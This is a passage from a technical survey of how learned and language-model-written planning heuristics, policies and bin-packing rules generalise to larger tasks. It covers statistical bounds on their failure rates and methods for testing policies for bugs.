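Pereira and colleagues report how many of 90 tasks their heuristics solve, but not the task size at which a heuristic begins to fail. Much of the research on learned planners also omits this size. For example, Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2024) conclude in *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* that heuristics computed by graph neural networks generalise to "much larger problems" than those in the training set. Measuring how much larger the problems can be, and how quickly performance falls as they grow, requires a different kind of experiment.

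*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment in nine domains. A graph neural network gives each state a value, and the policy moves to the unvisited successor with the lowest value. This is close to hill climbing, except that the policy keeps moving when no successor is an improvement. It cannot return to an earlier alternative, so it fails if it enters a dead end.

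### Why the competition tasks hide the decline

The 2023 competition has 30 hard Blocksworld tasks, with 160 to 500 blocks each. At least 311 of the 341 sizes in that range therefore have no task, and most of the others have only one. Coverage at a size with one task can only be 0% or 100%.

If a policy solved 90% of all tasks with 40 blocks and 10% of those with 80, with a steady decline in between, its results on the competition tasks would be a few scattered successes and failures separated by gaps. Gros and colleagues plotted one Blocksworld policy's performance as measured on the competition tasks and by their own method. The competition results were mostly 0% or 100%, while their method produced a curve that fell gradually as the number of blocks grew.

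### Measuring coverage one size at a time

Gros and colleagues define the size of a task as its number of objects, but planning task generators usually do not take that number as an input. The Childsnack generator, for example, takes the number of children, trays and sandwiches, then adds three tables, plus one portion of bread and one of filling for each child. A task with *c* children, *t* trays and *s* sandwiches therefore has 3*c* + *t* + *s* + 3 objects, and *s* must be at least *c*.

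To produce a task with *n* objects, a solver lists all input combinations that meet these conditions, and the procedure picks one at random. With at least one child and one tray, there are six combinations for 12 objects, five with one child and one with two.

The procedure keeps generating tasks of one size and running the policy on them until the estimate of coverage is precise enough. Gros and colleagues require a 90% confidence interval that extends at most five percentage points to either side. This takes about 270 tasks if the true coverage is 50%, and about 100 if it is 90%. The procedure then moves on to the next size, and stops when coverage has been below 30% at two sizes in a row.

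The interval is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If the planner has solved every task so far, the sample shows no variation and the calculated interval has zero width. The procedure therefore needs a minimum number of tasks per size, but Gros and colleagues do not state one. The confidence level also applies to each size separately, so among 50 sizes, about five estimates could be off by more than five percentage points.

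A policy fails a task if it does not reach the goal within a fixed number of actions. In Blocksworld the limit is 120 plus the number of blocks. If every block has to move, a plan needs at least two actions per block, so even a perfect policy would fail such tasks with more than 120 blocks. In Ferry the limit may matter sooner. Tasks with 148 objects have about 74 cars on average and a limit of 226 actions, and moving one car can take four actions: sail to it, load it, sail to its destination and unload it. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from the limit rather than bad decisions.

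### Choosing a policy by its results on larger tasks

Training produced 100 versions of each network, one after each pass through the training data. Gros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among them:

- *Loss* measures how far the network's predictions are from the decisions of an optimal planner, on a fixed set of about 12 tasks slightly larger than the training tasks.
- *Fixed coverage* counts how many of those same tasks the policy solves.
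- *Dynamic coverage* runs the policy on ten new tasks of each size, starting just above the largest training size, and continues until it solves fewer than three of the ten. The version with the highest sum of coverages wins.

All three methods chose from the same training runs, so the chosen policies differ only because of the selection method. The table gives the largest size each policy reached before its coverage fell below 30% and stayed there.

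| Domain | Largest training size | Loss | Fixed coverage | Dynamic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 15 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 15 | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Visitall (visiting every square of a grid) | 49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |
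| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Dynamic coverage did best in every domain, though in Blocksworld it reached only three blocks further than loss did. Its policies reached about two to ten times the largest training size. The figure for Ferry is a lower bound, because Gros and colleagues stopped that evaluation at 150 objects, when coverage was still above 30%.

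In Rovers and Logistics, the policies chosen by loss failed on tasks of sizes included in the training set. So agreement with a planner's decisions is a poor guide to whether a policy reaches the goal on its own. One likely reason is that a single wrong move can take the policy into states that the planner's plans never visit.

Fixed coverage did worse than loss in four of the nine domains, including Blocksworld, where it reached 24 blocks compared with 56 for loss. With only 12 tasks, many versions of a network can get the same score, and their scores don't distinguish between versions that solve all 12. Dynamic coverage avoids this by making the tasks harder until the policy fails.

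Gros and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger validation tasks, but dynamic coverage also uses many more tasks. A Blocksworld policy that performs well on tasks with up to 59 blocks is validated on 450 tasks, compared with 12 in the fixed set. Validating on 450 tasks of 15 to 17 blocks would show how much of the improvement comes from task size.

The dynamic results also do not test how far a policy generalises beyond the sizes of the validation tasks used to choose it. The evaluation tasks were new, but Gros and colleagues observed that the largest were often close in size to the largest validation tasks.

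The number of objects can also overstate how much harder the tasks become. A Childsnack task with 95 objects has only eight children on average, because most combinations of that size are largely trays and sandwiches. The competition's easy tasks have four to ten children. Still, the policy did generalise, since its training tasks had at most two.

### Heuristics chosen on small tasks

Corrêa and colleagues' sample-and-select method uses only the easy training tasks, with no validation set of larger ones. Of the five language models they tried, DeepSeek R1 did best, with 373 of 720 test tasks solved. The other four totals ranged from 214 to 305.

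In Spanner, the results suggest that the training tasks did little to distinguish good heuristics from bad ones. DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 test tasks. The other four models' heuristics solved 30 each, as did breadth-first search with no heuristic. Since 30 is also the number of easy tasks, unguided search can probably solve most of the training tasks too. A heuristic could then get a nearly perfect training score without giving any useful guidance. Gros and colleagues' remedy of making the tasks harder until candidates fail would also apply here, because it does not depend on the kind of program or network being evaluated.

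Corrêa and colleagues also compared DeepSeek R1's programs with a heuristic whose weights are learned statistically from patterns in a graph of the task. The programs solved 373 tasks and the statistical heuristic solved 371. The programs did better in Transport (59 to 28), while the statistical heuristic did better in Childsnack (31 to 22) and Sokoban (38 to 30). Both used greedy best-first search, but the statistical heuristic ran on the much faster C++ planner, so the similar totals do not mean that the two gave equally good guidance.

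### Perfect scores from six small tasks

Generalised plans don't use search. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had language models write such plans as Python programs for 17 domains. The model first writes a strategy in pseudocode and follows it to produce plans for small tasks, which a separate program checks for validity. After correcting the strategy, the model turns it into code and repairs the code in the same way.

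Each domain had only six small tasks for this debugging. In Ferry, these averaged eight objects, while the evaluation tasks averaged 45 and had up to 116. In Logistics, the averages were 12 and 54, and the largest evaluation task had 438 objects. Blocksworld tasks grew less, from an average of four blocks in debugging to a maximum of 20 in evaluation. Stein and colleagues ran each program on four random orderings of a task's objects and facts, and counted the task as solved only if all four runs succeeded. This exposes programs that depend on the order of the input.

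In 14 of the 17 domains, at least one of three runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a program that solved every evaluation task. Stein and colleagues read these programs and concluded that each solves every task its domain's generator can produce, whatever the size. Most loop over the goals and build a short sequence of actions for each one. If the code inside the loop handles every case, a larger task only requires more repetitions.

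That conclusion depends on the generator's restrictions. The Ferry programs, for instance, assume that no car is on board at the start and that the goal does not include the ferry's position. Manual analysis can also contain mistakes, which is one reason Stein and colleagues later turned to machine-checked proofs.

The perfect scores also depend on the run. All three runs were perfect in seven of the 14 domains, but the averages in the other seven were between 63% and 88%. Stein and colleagues identified the best run by its results on the evaluation tasks, which someone with only the six small tasks could not have done. Some of the weaker averages may come from runs that did not finish a program, since 11 of the DeepSeek runs across all configurations ended early.

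Familiar names may help a model find a strategy. Stein and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in seven domains. Average coverage stayed at 76% when they changed the story but kept the structure, for example by turning a ferry carrying cars into a squirrel carrying nuts. It fell to 35% when they replaced all names with labels such as "action_1". The model evidently relied on what the names mean, though it did not need to have seen the exact domain.

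### Packing rules that depend on their training data

A similar question arises in online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule assigns each to a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a standard rule, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues' FunSearch system used a language model to evolve rules that beat Best Fit on items drawn from particular distributions.

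In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five such evolved rules, three from FunSearch and two from a later system, with five rules designed by people on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections. Their main measure is the percentage by which the number of bins a rule uses exceeds a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

One FunSearch rule had evolved on five problems of 5,000 items each, with sizes drawn from one particular Weibull distribution. On new problems from the same distribution, its advantage over Best Fit grew with the number of items:

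| Items | Evolved rule, excess bins | Best Fit, excess bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.66% | 4.63% |
| 5,000 | 0.69% | 4.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 4.00% |

On the 12 other collections, the same rule averaged an excess of 113.21%, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit. It was the worst of the ten rules on every collection, including one that also used a Weibull distribution but with different parameters. A test that varied only the number of items would not have revealed this failure.

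One of the other evolved rules did better, coming second overall behind Best Fit. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) explain how it succeeds on its training distribution, where item sizes range from 20 to 100 and bins hold 150. The rule places an item in a bin where at most 7 units of space would remain, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the first bin where more than 21 units would remain.

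Suppose a bin has 60 units left and a 45-unit item arrives. Best Fit may put it there, leaving 15 units that no later item can use, because every item is at least 20 units. The evolved rule leaves the bin open for an item of 53 to 60 units, which would fill or nearly fill it, or for one of 38 units or less, after which another item might still fit.

Waiting helps only if enough items are still to come. With 500 items, the rule used about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 it did worse. The number 21 also makes sense only because no item is smaller than 20. If items of size 10 were common, a gap of 15 units would still be useful, and there would be no reason to avoid it. As with the fixed penalty in the Spanner heuristic discussed earlier, a constant that suits the training data can be wrong for other data.

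Sim and colleagues tried to improve the constants in the evolved rules with an automatic tuning program. Average results across the collections changed by at most 2.5%, and the researchers suggest that no amount of tuning would help rules this specialised. But they tuned each rule on problems from its original distribution, so the experiment does not show what tuning on a more varied set would achieve.

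A more varied training set may help. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used language models to evolve heuristics meant to work in any domain. They scored candidates by coverage and running time on ten tasks from each of ten domains. On eight domains not used in the evolution, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than any of the established heuristics they compared it with. They did not test a version evolved on fewer domains, so it is unclear how much the variety contributed.

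### What was learned and what was checked

These studies differ in what they learned, how they checked it and what they then measured.

| Study | What was learned | Basis for choosing or accepting it | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gros and colleagues | network weights | loss or coverage on larger tasks | coverage declines, at sizes that depend on the method of choice |
| Corrêa and colleagues | heuristic program | coverage on small tasks | 373 of 720 tasks solved with the best model |
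| Stein and colleagues | program that outputs plans | valid plans for six small tasks | at least one perfect run in 14 of 17 domains |
| Sim and colleagues | packing rule | few bins on one distribution | from second to last place among ten rules |
| Gestrin and Seipp | heuristic program for any domain | coverage and time in ten domains | best total in eight new domains |
| Pereira and colleagues | heuristic program | direct property on small tasks | one stuck run, many timeouts |

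None of these studies compared a network and a program on the same tasks after the same check, so the table can't establish whether programs generalise better than networks. In Blocksworld, Gros and colleagues' best policy fell below 30% coverage beyond 59 blocks, while Pereira and colleagues' programs solved tasks with at least 160. But the programs came from a large language model that had probably been trained on text about Blocksworld, whereas the networks learned from small tasks alone. The checks and limits also differed.

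The domain can also matter more than the method or the check. Gros and colleagues left Miconic and Spanner out of their comparison because every policy they trained there reached 100% coverage, and they left out Floortile because no network solved any task. Any check would seem good enough in a study that included only domains like Miconic.

Even coverage means different things for policies and heuristics. A policy fails a task if it does not reach the goal within a set number of actions, whereas a heuristic used with greedy best-first search may fail simply because the search was slow.

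Two of the comparisons isolate a single factor better than the others. Gros and colleagues varied only the method of choosing among the same networks, and Pereira and colleagues had the same language model write heuristics with and without the direct property. Combining the two designs would help explain the 829 timeouts in Pereira and colleagues' test. Running their programs on newly generated tasks of each size, with a limit on the number of actions instead of the time, would show whether hill climbing starts getting stuck at some size or just becomes too slow.

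## What statistical bounds can promise

Each of the three checked Miconic programs solved all 90 test tasks. A program that fails on one task in 100 would still solve all 90 about 40% of the time, since 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A perfect score therefore does not rule out failures on other tasks, but statistics can put an upper bound on the failure rate.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a heuristic fails on a share *p* of all tasks of some kind. If a tester draws *n* tasks of that kind independently, the heuristic passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *zero-failure bound*:

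*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate is higher than this bound, the chance of *n* passes in a row is less than 5%. After *n* passes, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the bound. The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low in at most 5% of tests. The probability that a particular heuristic's failure rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

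| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, so it shrinks as the test grows but never reaches zero.

For a single Miconic program, 90 completed tasks give an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate. To cover all three programs at once, the tester has to divide the 5% chance of error by three, which raises the limit for each program to 4.4%. Pooling their 270 passes to get a limit of 1.1% would be wrong, because the programs may have different failure rates and they all ran on the same 90 tasks.

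In Sokoban, each program completed only 30 tasks, which gives a limit of 9.5%. Both limits apply only to failures of hill climbing along the one path it took, so the heuristic may fail to be direct on a larger share of tasks.

### Where the conditions fail

The formula depends on three conditions:

- **Independent draws:** the result on one task must not affect the chance of passing another.
- **The same distribution in use:** the tasks that the heuristic later solves must come from the same source as the test tasks, in the same proportions.
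- **No informative dropouts:** whether a result is missing must not depend on what the result would have been.

If the 90 tasks consisted of nine groups of ten near-copies, they would provide little more evidence than nine independent tasks, and the limit would be 28%. If the sizes are fixed in advance and a generator produces a random task at each size, the formula still holds for the average failure rate over those sizes. This is because the chance of passing every task is the product of the separate chances, which is largest, for a given average failure rate, when all the failure rates are equal.

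However, an average can hide failures among the large tasks. Only 30 of the Miconic tasks are hard, so the limit for hard tasks alone is 9.5%. For a size with a single test task, it is 95%. No test task has more than 485 passengers, so the test gives no limit for tasks above that number. An earlier section described a Blocksworld heuristic that runs a 111-step calculation. A million passes on random tasks with up to 110 blocks would give it a limit of 0.0003%, although it fails on practically every larger task.

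Timeouts break the condition on dropouts. Each Sokoban program timed out on 60 of its 90 tasks, and the 9.5% is calculated only from the other 30. Suppose a program gets stuck on every maze with more than four boxes, but only after ten minutes. With a five-minute limit, the test would record 30 plans, 60 timeouts and no stuck states. The 9.5% would be correct for runs that end within five minutes, but hill climbing would eventually get stuck on two thirds of the mazes.

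One solution is to count every timeout as a failure. With 60 failures in 90 tasks, the upper limit on the rate of failing to find a plan within five minutes is about 75%. Another is to make a claim only about a category defined before the test. If the 30 solved mazes are all the easy mazes in the test, no easy maze dropped out, and 9.5% is a valid limit for easy mazes.

### Why the training tasks do not count

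The accepted Blocksworld programs passed all 99 training tasks. Putting *n* = 99 into the formula gives a bound of 3.0%, but the formula is based on how likely random tasks are to miss the faults of a fixed program. Pereira and colleagues' repair loop keeps replacing the program until one passes every training task, so every accepted program has a perfect training score, whatever its failure rate on other tasks.

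This problem is called *adaptive reuse* because the same data are used to shape a program and then to judge it. It affects some training tasks more than others, because the check stops at the first failure. In the published Blocksworld trace, no program before the fifth had run on tasks 75 to 99. One of these 25 tasks, the largest, appears in the initial prompt, but the other 24 had no influence on the fifth program.

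If the fifth program passed those 24 tasks, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 11.7% on its failure rate. That limit is still too low, because the loop could have tried up to eleven programs, and each could have passed by luck. Dividing the 5% allowed chance of error among eleven programs raises the limit to 20%.

In the two Blocksworld runs that accepted the first program, the model had seen only the two training tasks in the prompt. The same calculation with the other 97 training tasks gives a limit of 5.4%. These limits apply only to tasks like the training tasks, which have at most 29 blocks, and only to faults that the check can find within 30 seconds.

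### The price of choosing among programs

A cleaner remedy is to set aside tasks that never influence how the programs are written. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did this for programs that sort inputs into two classes. A language model wrote up to five programs from 100 labelled examples. The researchers used another 100 examples only to choose the best program, and never gave the model the results.

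Choosing the best of several programs still has a price, since one of them may do well by luck. A program with a failure rate above ε passes *m* independent tasks with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If the choice is from a set H of |H| programs, the chance that any such program passes is at most |H| times as large. Setting this to δ, the accepted risk of error, gives the bound

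ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

For five programs, 100 tasks and δ = 5%, the limit is 4.6%.

Singhal and colleagues' theorem also allows for mistakes on the examples used to choose a program. It adds 2√(ln(4*k*/δ)/(2*m*)) to an error rate that at least one of the *k* programs is very likely to achieve. With *k* = 5 programs, *m* = 100 examples and δ = 5%, this adds 35 percentage points, so allowing for mistakes makes the bound much looser when the sample is this small.

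The bound with |H| also holds under adaptive reuse if H contains every program the loop could have produced from any training set, though this makes H enormous. The bound then holds for all of these programs at once, so it does not matter how the loop arrived at the one it accepted.

A program of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 16,000 bits. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length, so ln|H| is about 11,090. With 99 training tasks, the bound on the failure rate is (11,090 + 3)/99 ≈ 112. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so this bound does not restrict it.

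Bringing the bound below 1 would take 11,094 tasks, and bringing it down to 5% would take about 222,000. With 99 tasks, the bound is below 1 only for programs of at most 138 bits, or 17 characters. Singhal and colleagues use a version that doesn't require fixing the program's length in advance, which adds only about 16 to the 11,090.

A program can be accurate even when its bound is uninformative. One of Singhal and colleagues' tasks is to determine whether the number of ones among ten unknown positions of a 100-bit string is even or odd. For a short program that solves it, they calculate an error limit of about 0.5% from 100,000 examples. With the 200 examples that the language model's method used, the same calculation gives about 250%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Yet the program that GPT-5-Thinking wrote with access to tools scored 100% on 10,000 fresh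 examples. If that means no mistakes at all, the zero-failure bound puts its error rate below 0.03%, a far tighter limit than one from a bound that has to cover every possible program.

Treating every string of 2,000 characters as equally likely also makes the bound looser than necessary, since most such strings are not valid Python. The bound remains valid if ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|, where P is the probability that the model would write this program before seeing any of the training tasks. If P were one in a million, the limit with 99 tasks would be 17%. But P cannot be calculated from the repair prompts, because they contain training tasks. Pereira and colleagues do not report P for their programs.

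### Bounds for learned search heuristics

*Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) gives similar bounds for learned search heuristics that can assign any value to each of *n* fixed states. The bounds, which depend on *n*, cover how many random tasks are needed for a heuristic's average performance on them to be a reliable guide to its average on new tasks. Runs that time out still count toward the average, with the time limit as their running time.

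Their bounds use the *pseudo-dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of heuristics is and plays the role of ln|H|. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, greedy best-first search depends only on how a heuristic ranks the states. *n* states can be ranked in *n*! ways, and ln(*n*!) grows roughly like *n* ln *n*. For A\*, which also takes path costs into account, their general bound grows like *n*² ln *n*. They also prove that the pseudo-dimension grows at least in proportion to *n* for both searches.

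Even the small swap task in Blocksworld has 125 states, and ln(125!) is about 482. By the formula in the previous section, a limit of 5% would take about 9,700 random start states. With the goal fixed, there are only 125 states to start from, so testing them all would be easier.

Sakaue and Oki's result covers tasks of different sizes only if they all fit into the same fixed set of states and have the same goal. It also excludes heuristics that read features of the individual task, such as the programs from the repair loop, which take the objects and goal of each new task as input.

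In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) study heuristics that should never overestimate the distance to the goal. They assume one fixed graph of states, equal action costs and start states drawn independently from one distribution. Most of their theorems also fix the goal.

One theorem links overestimates to plan cost. If A\* can return to a state after finding a cheaper path to it, the plan it finds costs at most as much extra as the largest overestimate on an optimal path. For example, if the heuristic is never more than 2 too high along such a path, the plan costs at most 2 more than necessary. A second theorem bounds the average of this largest overestimate over all start states. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most the average in the sample plus

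Ĥ √((*n* + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of sampled start states and Ĥ is the largest possible value of the overestimate.

The experiments use the Rubik's Cube, which has 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states. A *pattern database* stores exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as one with only the eight corner pieces. Since ignoring pieces never makes the puzzle harder, these distances never overestimate those in the full puzzle. The corner puzzle has about 88 million states. To reduce the added term to a tenth of Ĥ, N must be about 100 times *n*, or 8.8 billion start states. Checking all 88 million states would take much less computation and leave no uncertainty.

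Futuhi and Sturtevant also derive bounds that depend mainly on the size of a neural network, including one for goals that vary within the same graph. The bound grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers. Their network for the corner puzzle takes up 1.89 MB, enough for several hundred thousand weights, so this bound too requires far more samples than a planning domain's 99 training tasks.

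They trained such networks to reproduce pattern databases in much less memory. Their method rewards the network for putting probability on any value up to the correct one, and rewards closer values more. The table compares the share of states overestimated under this method with the share under standard training. Multiplying the first share by the size of the database gives the approximate number of overestimated states.

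| Pieces in the simplified puzzle | States | Overestimated, new method | Approximate number | Overestimated, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 0.00003% | 30 | 0.2% |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 0.009% | 4,000 | 9% |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 0.002% | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 6 edges, as a difference from 4 edges | 42,577,920 | 0.0003% | 100 | 15% |

Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner heuristic as fully admissible, but the rate they report implies about 30 exceptions. A value above the database entry may still be below the true distance in the full puzzle, so the rates of overestimation there could be lower. However, the rates weight every state equally, while a search may visit the overestimated states more often than others.

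If a network's estimates never exceeded the entries in the corner database, the network would be admissible for every state of the cube, because each state corresponds to an entry. A complete check of the smaller corner puzzle would then establish admissibility for the full cube, but only for the 3×3×3 cube. Larger cubes have different graphs, as do Blocksworld tasks with more blocks, and none of these bounds extends from one graph to another.

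### When the tasks in use are different

A bound on the failure rate for one distribution of tasks can also give a bound for another if the difference between the distributions is limited. Suppose no task is more than *w* times as likely in use as in the test. Then the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the rate in the test, because each failing task contributes at most *w* times as much to it.

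A third of the Miconic test tasks are hard. For a user who has only hard tasks of the same kind, *w* is 3 and the 3.3% limit rises to 9.8%, close to the 9.5% calculated directly from the 30 hard tasks. If only one test task in 50 had been hard, *w* would be 50 and the limit would exceed 100%. If some tasks in use could never have appeared in the test, no finite *w* exists.

The user may instead know what share of the tasks lies outside the tested range. If at most 10% of them are larger than any test task and the rest resemble the test, then in the worst case the heuristic fails on all the larger ones, and the limit rises from 3.3% to about 13%. By the same reasoning, the training tasks can guarantee little for the competition's test set. *LeanPlan* reports that 66% of the test tasks have more objects than any training task in their domain, and even a heuristic that never failed at the training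 sizes could fail on all of these.

Both methods require knowledge of the tasks in use, and neither bounds the failure rate on tasks larger than the largest tested. Such a bound requires an assumption about how the failure rate changes with size. For example, if the rate grows no faster than the number of blocks, a bound of 1% at 100 blocks implies a bound of 5% at 500.

The earlier program that recognises deadlocks of up to 14 blocks would violate this assumption, since it never fails on tasks with up to 29 blocks but can fail on larger ones. The assumption has to be justified by an analysis of the program or a proof that covers every size, not by results from small tasks.

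Singhal and colleagues trained networks and had a language model write programs, using 200 examples of length 10 in each case, then tested both on inputs of up to length 100. The networks learned to handle the short inputs but fell to about 50% accuracy on long ones, no better than guessing. The programs remained accurate, and in two of the three tasks the model had written rules that work at any length. A network and a program with the same score on fresh inputs of length 10 would have the same zero-failure bound.

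## What a missed counterexample does and how to look for one

A 3.3% limit on the failure rate, like the one for a single Miconic program, still allows about one failure in 30 tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does and whether anyone would notice it.

### When hill climbing stops

When hill climbing gets stuck, the planner detects this immediately, because it has just computed the values of all the successors. If hill climbing reaches a goal, the plan is valid no matter how faulty the heuristic is, because the planner has simulated every action and the heuristic only influences which states it tries.

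The planner can then run greedy best-first search, which should start from the initial state because the stuck state may be a dead end. This second search can recover most of the failures, as it did in the earlier results for the unchecked Miconic program from sample-and-select.

A planner that waits for hill climbing to get stuck before starting the other search may spend a long time on a very long descent. Alternating between the two searches avoids this and takes at most about twice as long as the faster one alone.

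This fallback can fail in planners that discard every state whose heuristic value is infinity. DeepSeek R1's Spanner program gives every state that value if the man is not called "bob", so in such a planner, best-first search with the same program would discard every state and report that no plan exists. The second search should keep these states or use a different heuristic.

### When A\* returns a plan that is too expensive

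The heuristic affects how fast A\* searches, and if it overestimates, A\* may also return a suboptimal plan. A task with four states, including the initial state s₀ and the goal g, is enough to show this.

| State | Actions and their costs | True remaining cost | Heuristic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | to a (1), to b (1) | 2 | 2 |
| a | to g (1) | 1 | 3 |
| b | to g (2) | 2 | 2 |
| g | none | 0 | 0 |

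The plan through a costs 2 and the plan through b costs 3. The heuristic is exact except at a, where it is 2 too high. A\* always expands the state with the lowest sum of path cost and heuristic value:

1. It expands s₀. State a gets the sum 1 + 3 = 4, and b gets 1 + 2 = 3.
2. It expands b. The goal g gets the sum 3 + 0 = 3.
3. It selects g, because 3 is less than 4, and returns the plan through b.

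With the correct value of 1, state a would have had the sum 2, and A\* would have found the cheaper plan.

This run shows no sign of a mistake, since the plan is valid and the search ended normally. Checking the heuristic for consistency on every action the search generated would not reveal one either, because the heuristic value falls by no more than the action's cost on the steps from s₀ to a, s₀ to b and b to g. The only violation is on the step from a to g, where the value falls by 3 at a cost of 1. A\* never generates that step because the inflated value of a keeps it from expanding a.

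An incorrect infinite value can do more damage. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues point out that an admissible heuristic returns infinity only for dead ends, so A\* can safely discard those states. If a faulty heuristic gave both a and b that value, A\* would report that this solvable task has no plan.

### How much the check has to guarantee

When hill climbing has a fallback search, a missed counterexample only adds search time. If 3.3% of tasks need a five-minute fallback search, this adds an average of about ten seconds per task. A training check that makes failures rare is good enough for this use, even if it doesn't certify the heuristic.

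With A\*, the same failure rate could give one plan in 30 a higher cost than necessary, and the user could not tell which. Anyone who needs the lowest-cost plan every time therefore needs a guarantee that covers every task. A weaker guarantee is enough for a user who can tolerate some extra cost, because by Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem, a limit on the overestimates along an optimal path also limits the extra cost. In the example, the overestimate of 2 led to an extra cost of 1.

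A stuck hill climber is harmless only if the planner simulates actions before anyone executes them. If a robot executes each action as soon as the search chooses it, a bad step may be irreversible, such as walking past a needed spanner in the Spanner domain. The failure is then visible, but searching again can't repair it.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) studies such mistakes in policies whose actions can have several outcomes. In the paper, a state is safe if some policy can avoid every forbidden situation from there, whatever the outcomes. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. For example, a driving policy has a fault if it accelerates towards a wall, but not if an object crashes into the car and no policy could have prevented it.

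The crash alone does not show which decision was wrong. It may have been a turn the car took 27 steps earlier, when the crash was still avoidable. Jain and colleagues therefore work backwards along the failed run and test whether each state is safe. In their experiments, a search often proved quickly that a state was safe, sometimes by changing just one of the policy's decisions on each run.

In classical planning, where every outcome is known, the simplest protection is to finish the plan in simulation before executing any of it. If there is no time for that, the check has to rule out steps into dead ends in advance.

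### New tasks and unusual states

The most direct way to look for further counterexamples is to generate tasks of increasing size, as Gros and colleagues did, but record stuck states rather than coverage. The complete depth-first check may still finish on tasks slightly larger than the training tasks. On larger tasks, a tester can run hill climbing many times, choosing at random among the improving successors.

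Random choices can reveal faults that a fixed rule always avoids. Under the earlier Spanner heuristic, for example, picking up a spanner and walking past it both lower the value. Suppose a task has ten loose nuts and ten spanners, each at its own location. A random hill climber picks up each spanner or walks past it with equal probability, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of collecting all ten. A single random run therefore almost certainly exposes the fault.

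A generator may also leave out whole types of tasks. For example, tasks from the Ferry generator always start without a car on board. Random walks can fill such gaps, because any solvable state they reach can serve as the initial state of a new task with the same goal. However, some of these states may never occur in use.

### Automatic testing of action policies

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an automatic test for policies. It defines a *bug* as a state from which another policy would do better, either because the tested policy fails to reach a reachable goal or because it reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary.

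The method builds a pool of test states, starting with the task's initial state. It repeatedly picks a state from the pool and takes a random walk of one to five steps, favouring successors from which the policy needs a long plan. The state where the walk ends becomes a candidate for the pool. If the policy fails from a successor, that successor becomes a candidate at once. The method adds only candidates that contain a fact, or a pair of facts, not yet in the pool.

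Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for a whole domain, in ten domains. They used only tasks that the policy had already solved from the initial state, which an ordinary test would count as passes. For the 24 such tasks in Blocksworld, the average pool of test states held about 145 states, and the policy failed from about 116 of them, although every Blocksworld state is solvable. The failing states formed about eight connected groups per task, so the policy probably had far fewer separate weaknesses than failing states.

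The method steers its walks toward states where the policy does badly, so the proportion of failures in the pool does not estimate how often the policy fails in use. In Blocksworld, an average of 64.4% of pool states were failures with this steering, compared with 8.5% when actions were chosen uniformly.

In domains with dead ends, a policy may fail because the goal is unreachable from the state where it starts. In Spanner, the policy reached the goal from about 3 of 143 pool states per task. An exact solvability test showed that all the others were dead ends, so none of these failures was a bug.

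Finding suboptimal plans is harder, since deciding whether a plan is optimal is as hard as optimal planning. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that lower bounds on the cost do not help to confirm such a bug. If a plan costs 3 and the lower bound is 2, a plan of cost 2 might not exist, so the tester has to show that a lower-cost plan exists.

One of their methods runs the policy again from every state up to two steps away. The same method would expose the mistake in the four-state example. Running A\* from state a gives a plan of cost 1, and reaching a costs another 1, so the plan of cost 3 was suboptimal. In Blocksworld, this and two other methods found many such silent failures, showing that the policy's plan was suboptimal from 56.5% of the states where it reached the goal.

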